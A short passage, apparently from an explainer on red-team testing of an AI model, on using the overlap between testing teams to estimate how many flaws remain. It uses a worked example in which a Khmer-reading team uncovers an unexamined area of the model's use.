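The most likely errors make the estimate too low, so a high estimate of remaining flaws is a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is weak evidence that the search is nearly complete. A better check is to bring in a team with different knowledge. Suppose a third team reads Khmer and finds 25 flaws, only one of which is among the 58 already known. The formula then gives 58 × 25 / 1 = 1,450 flaws in total, which is probably much too high because teams that work in different languages are unlikely to find the same flaws. But the 24 new flaws are real, and they show that the first two teams left a whole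 area of the model's use unexamined.
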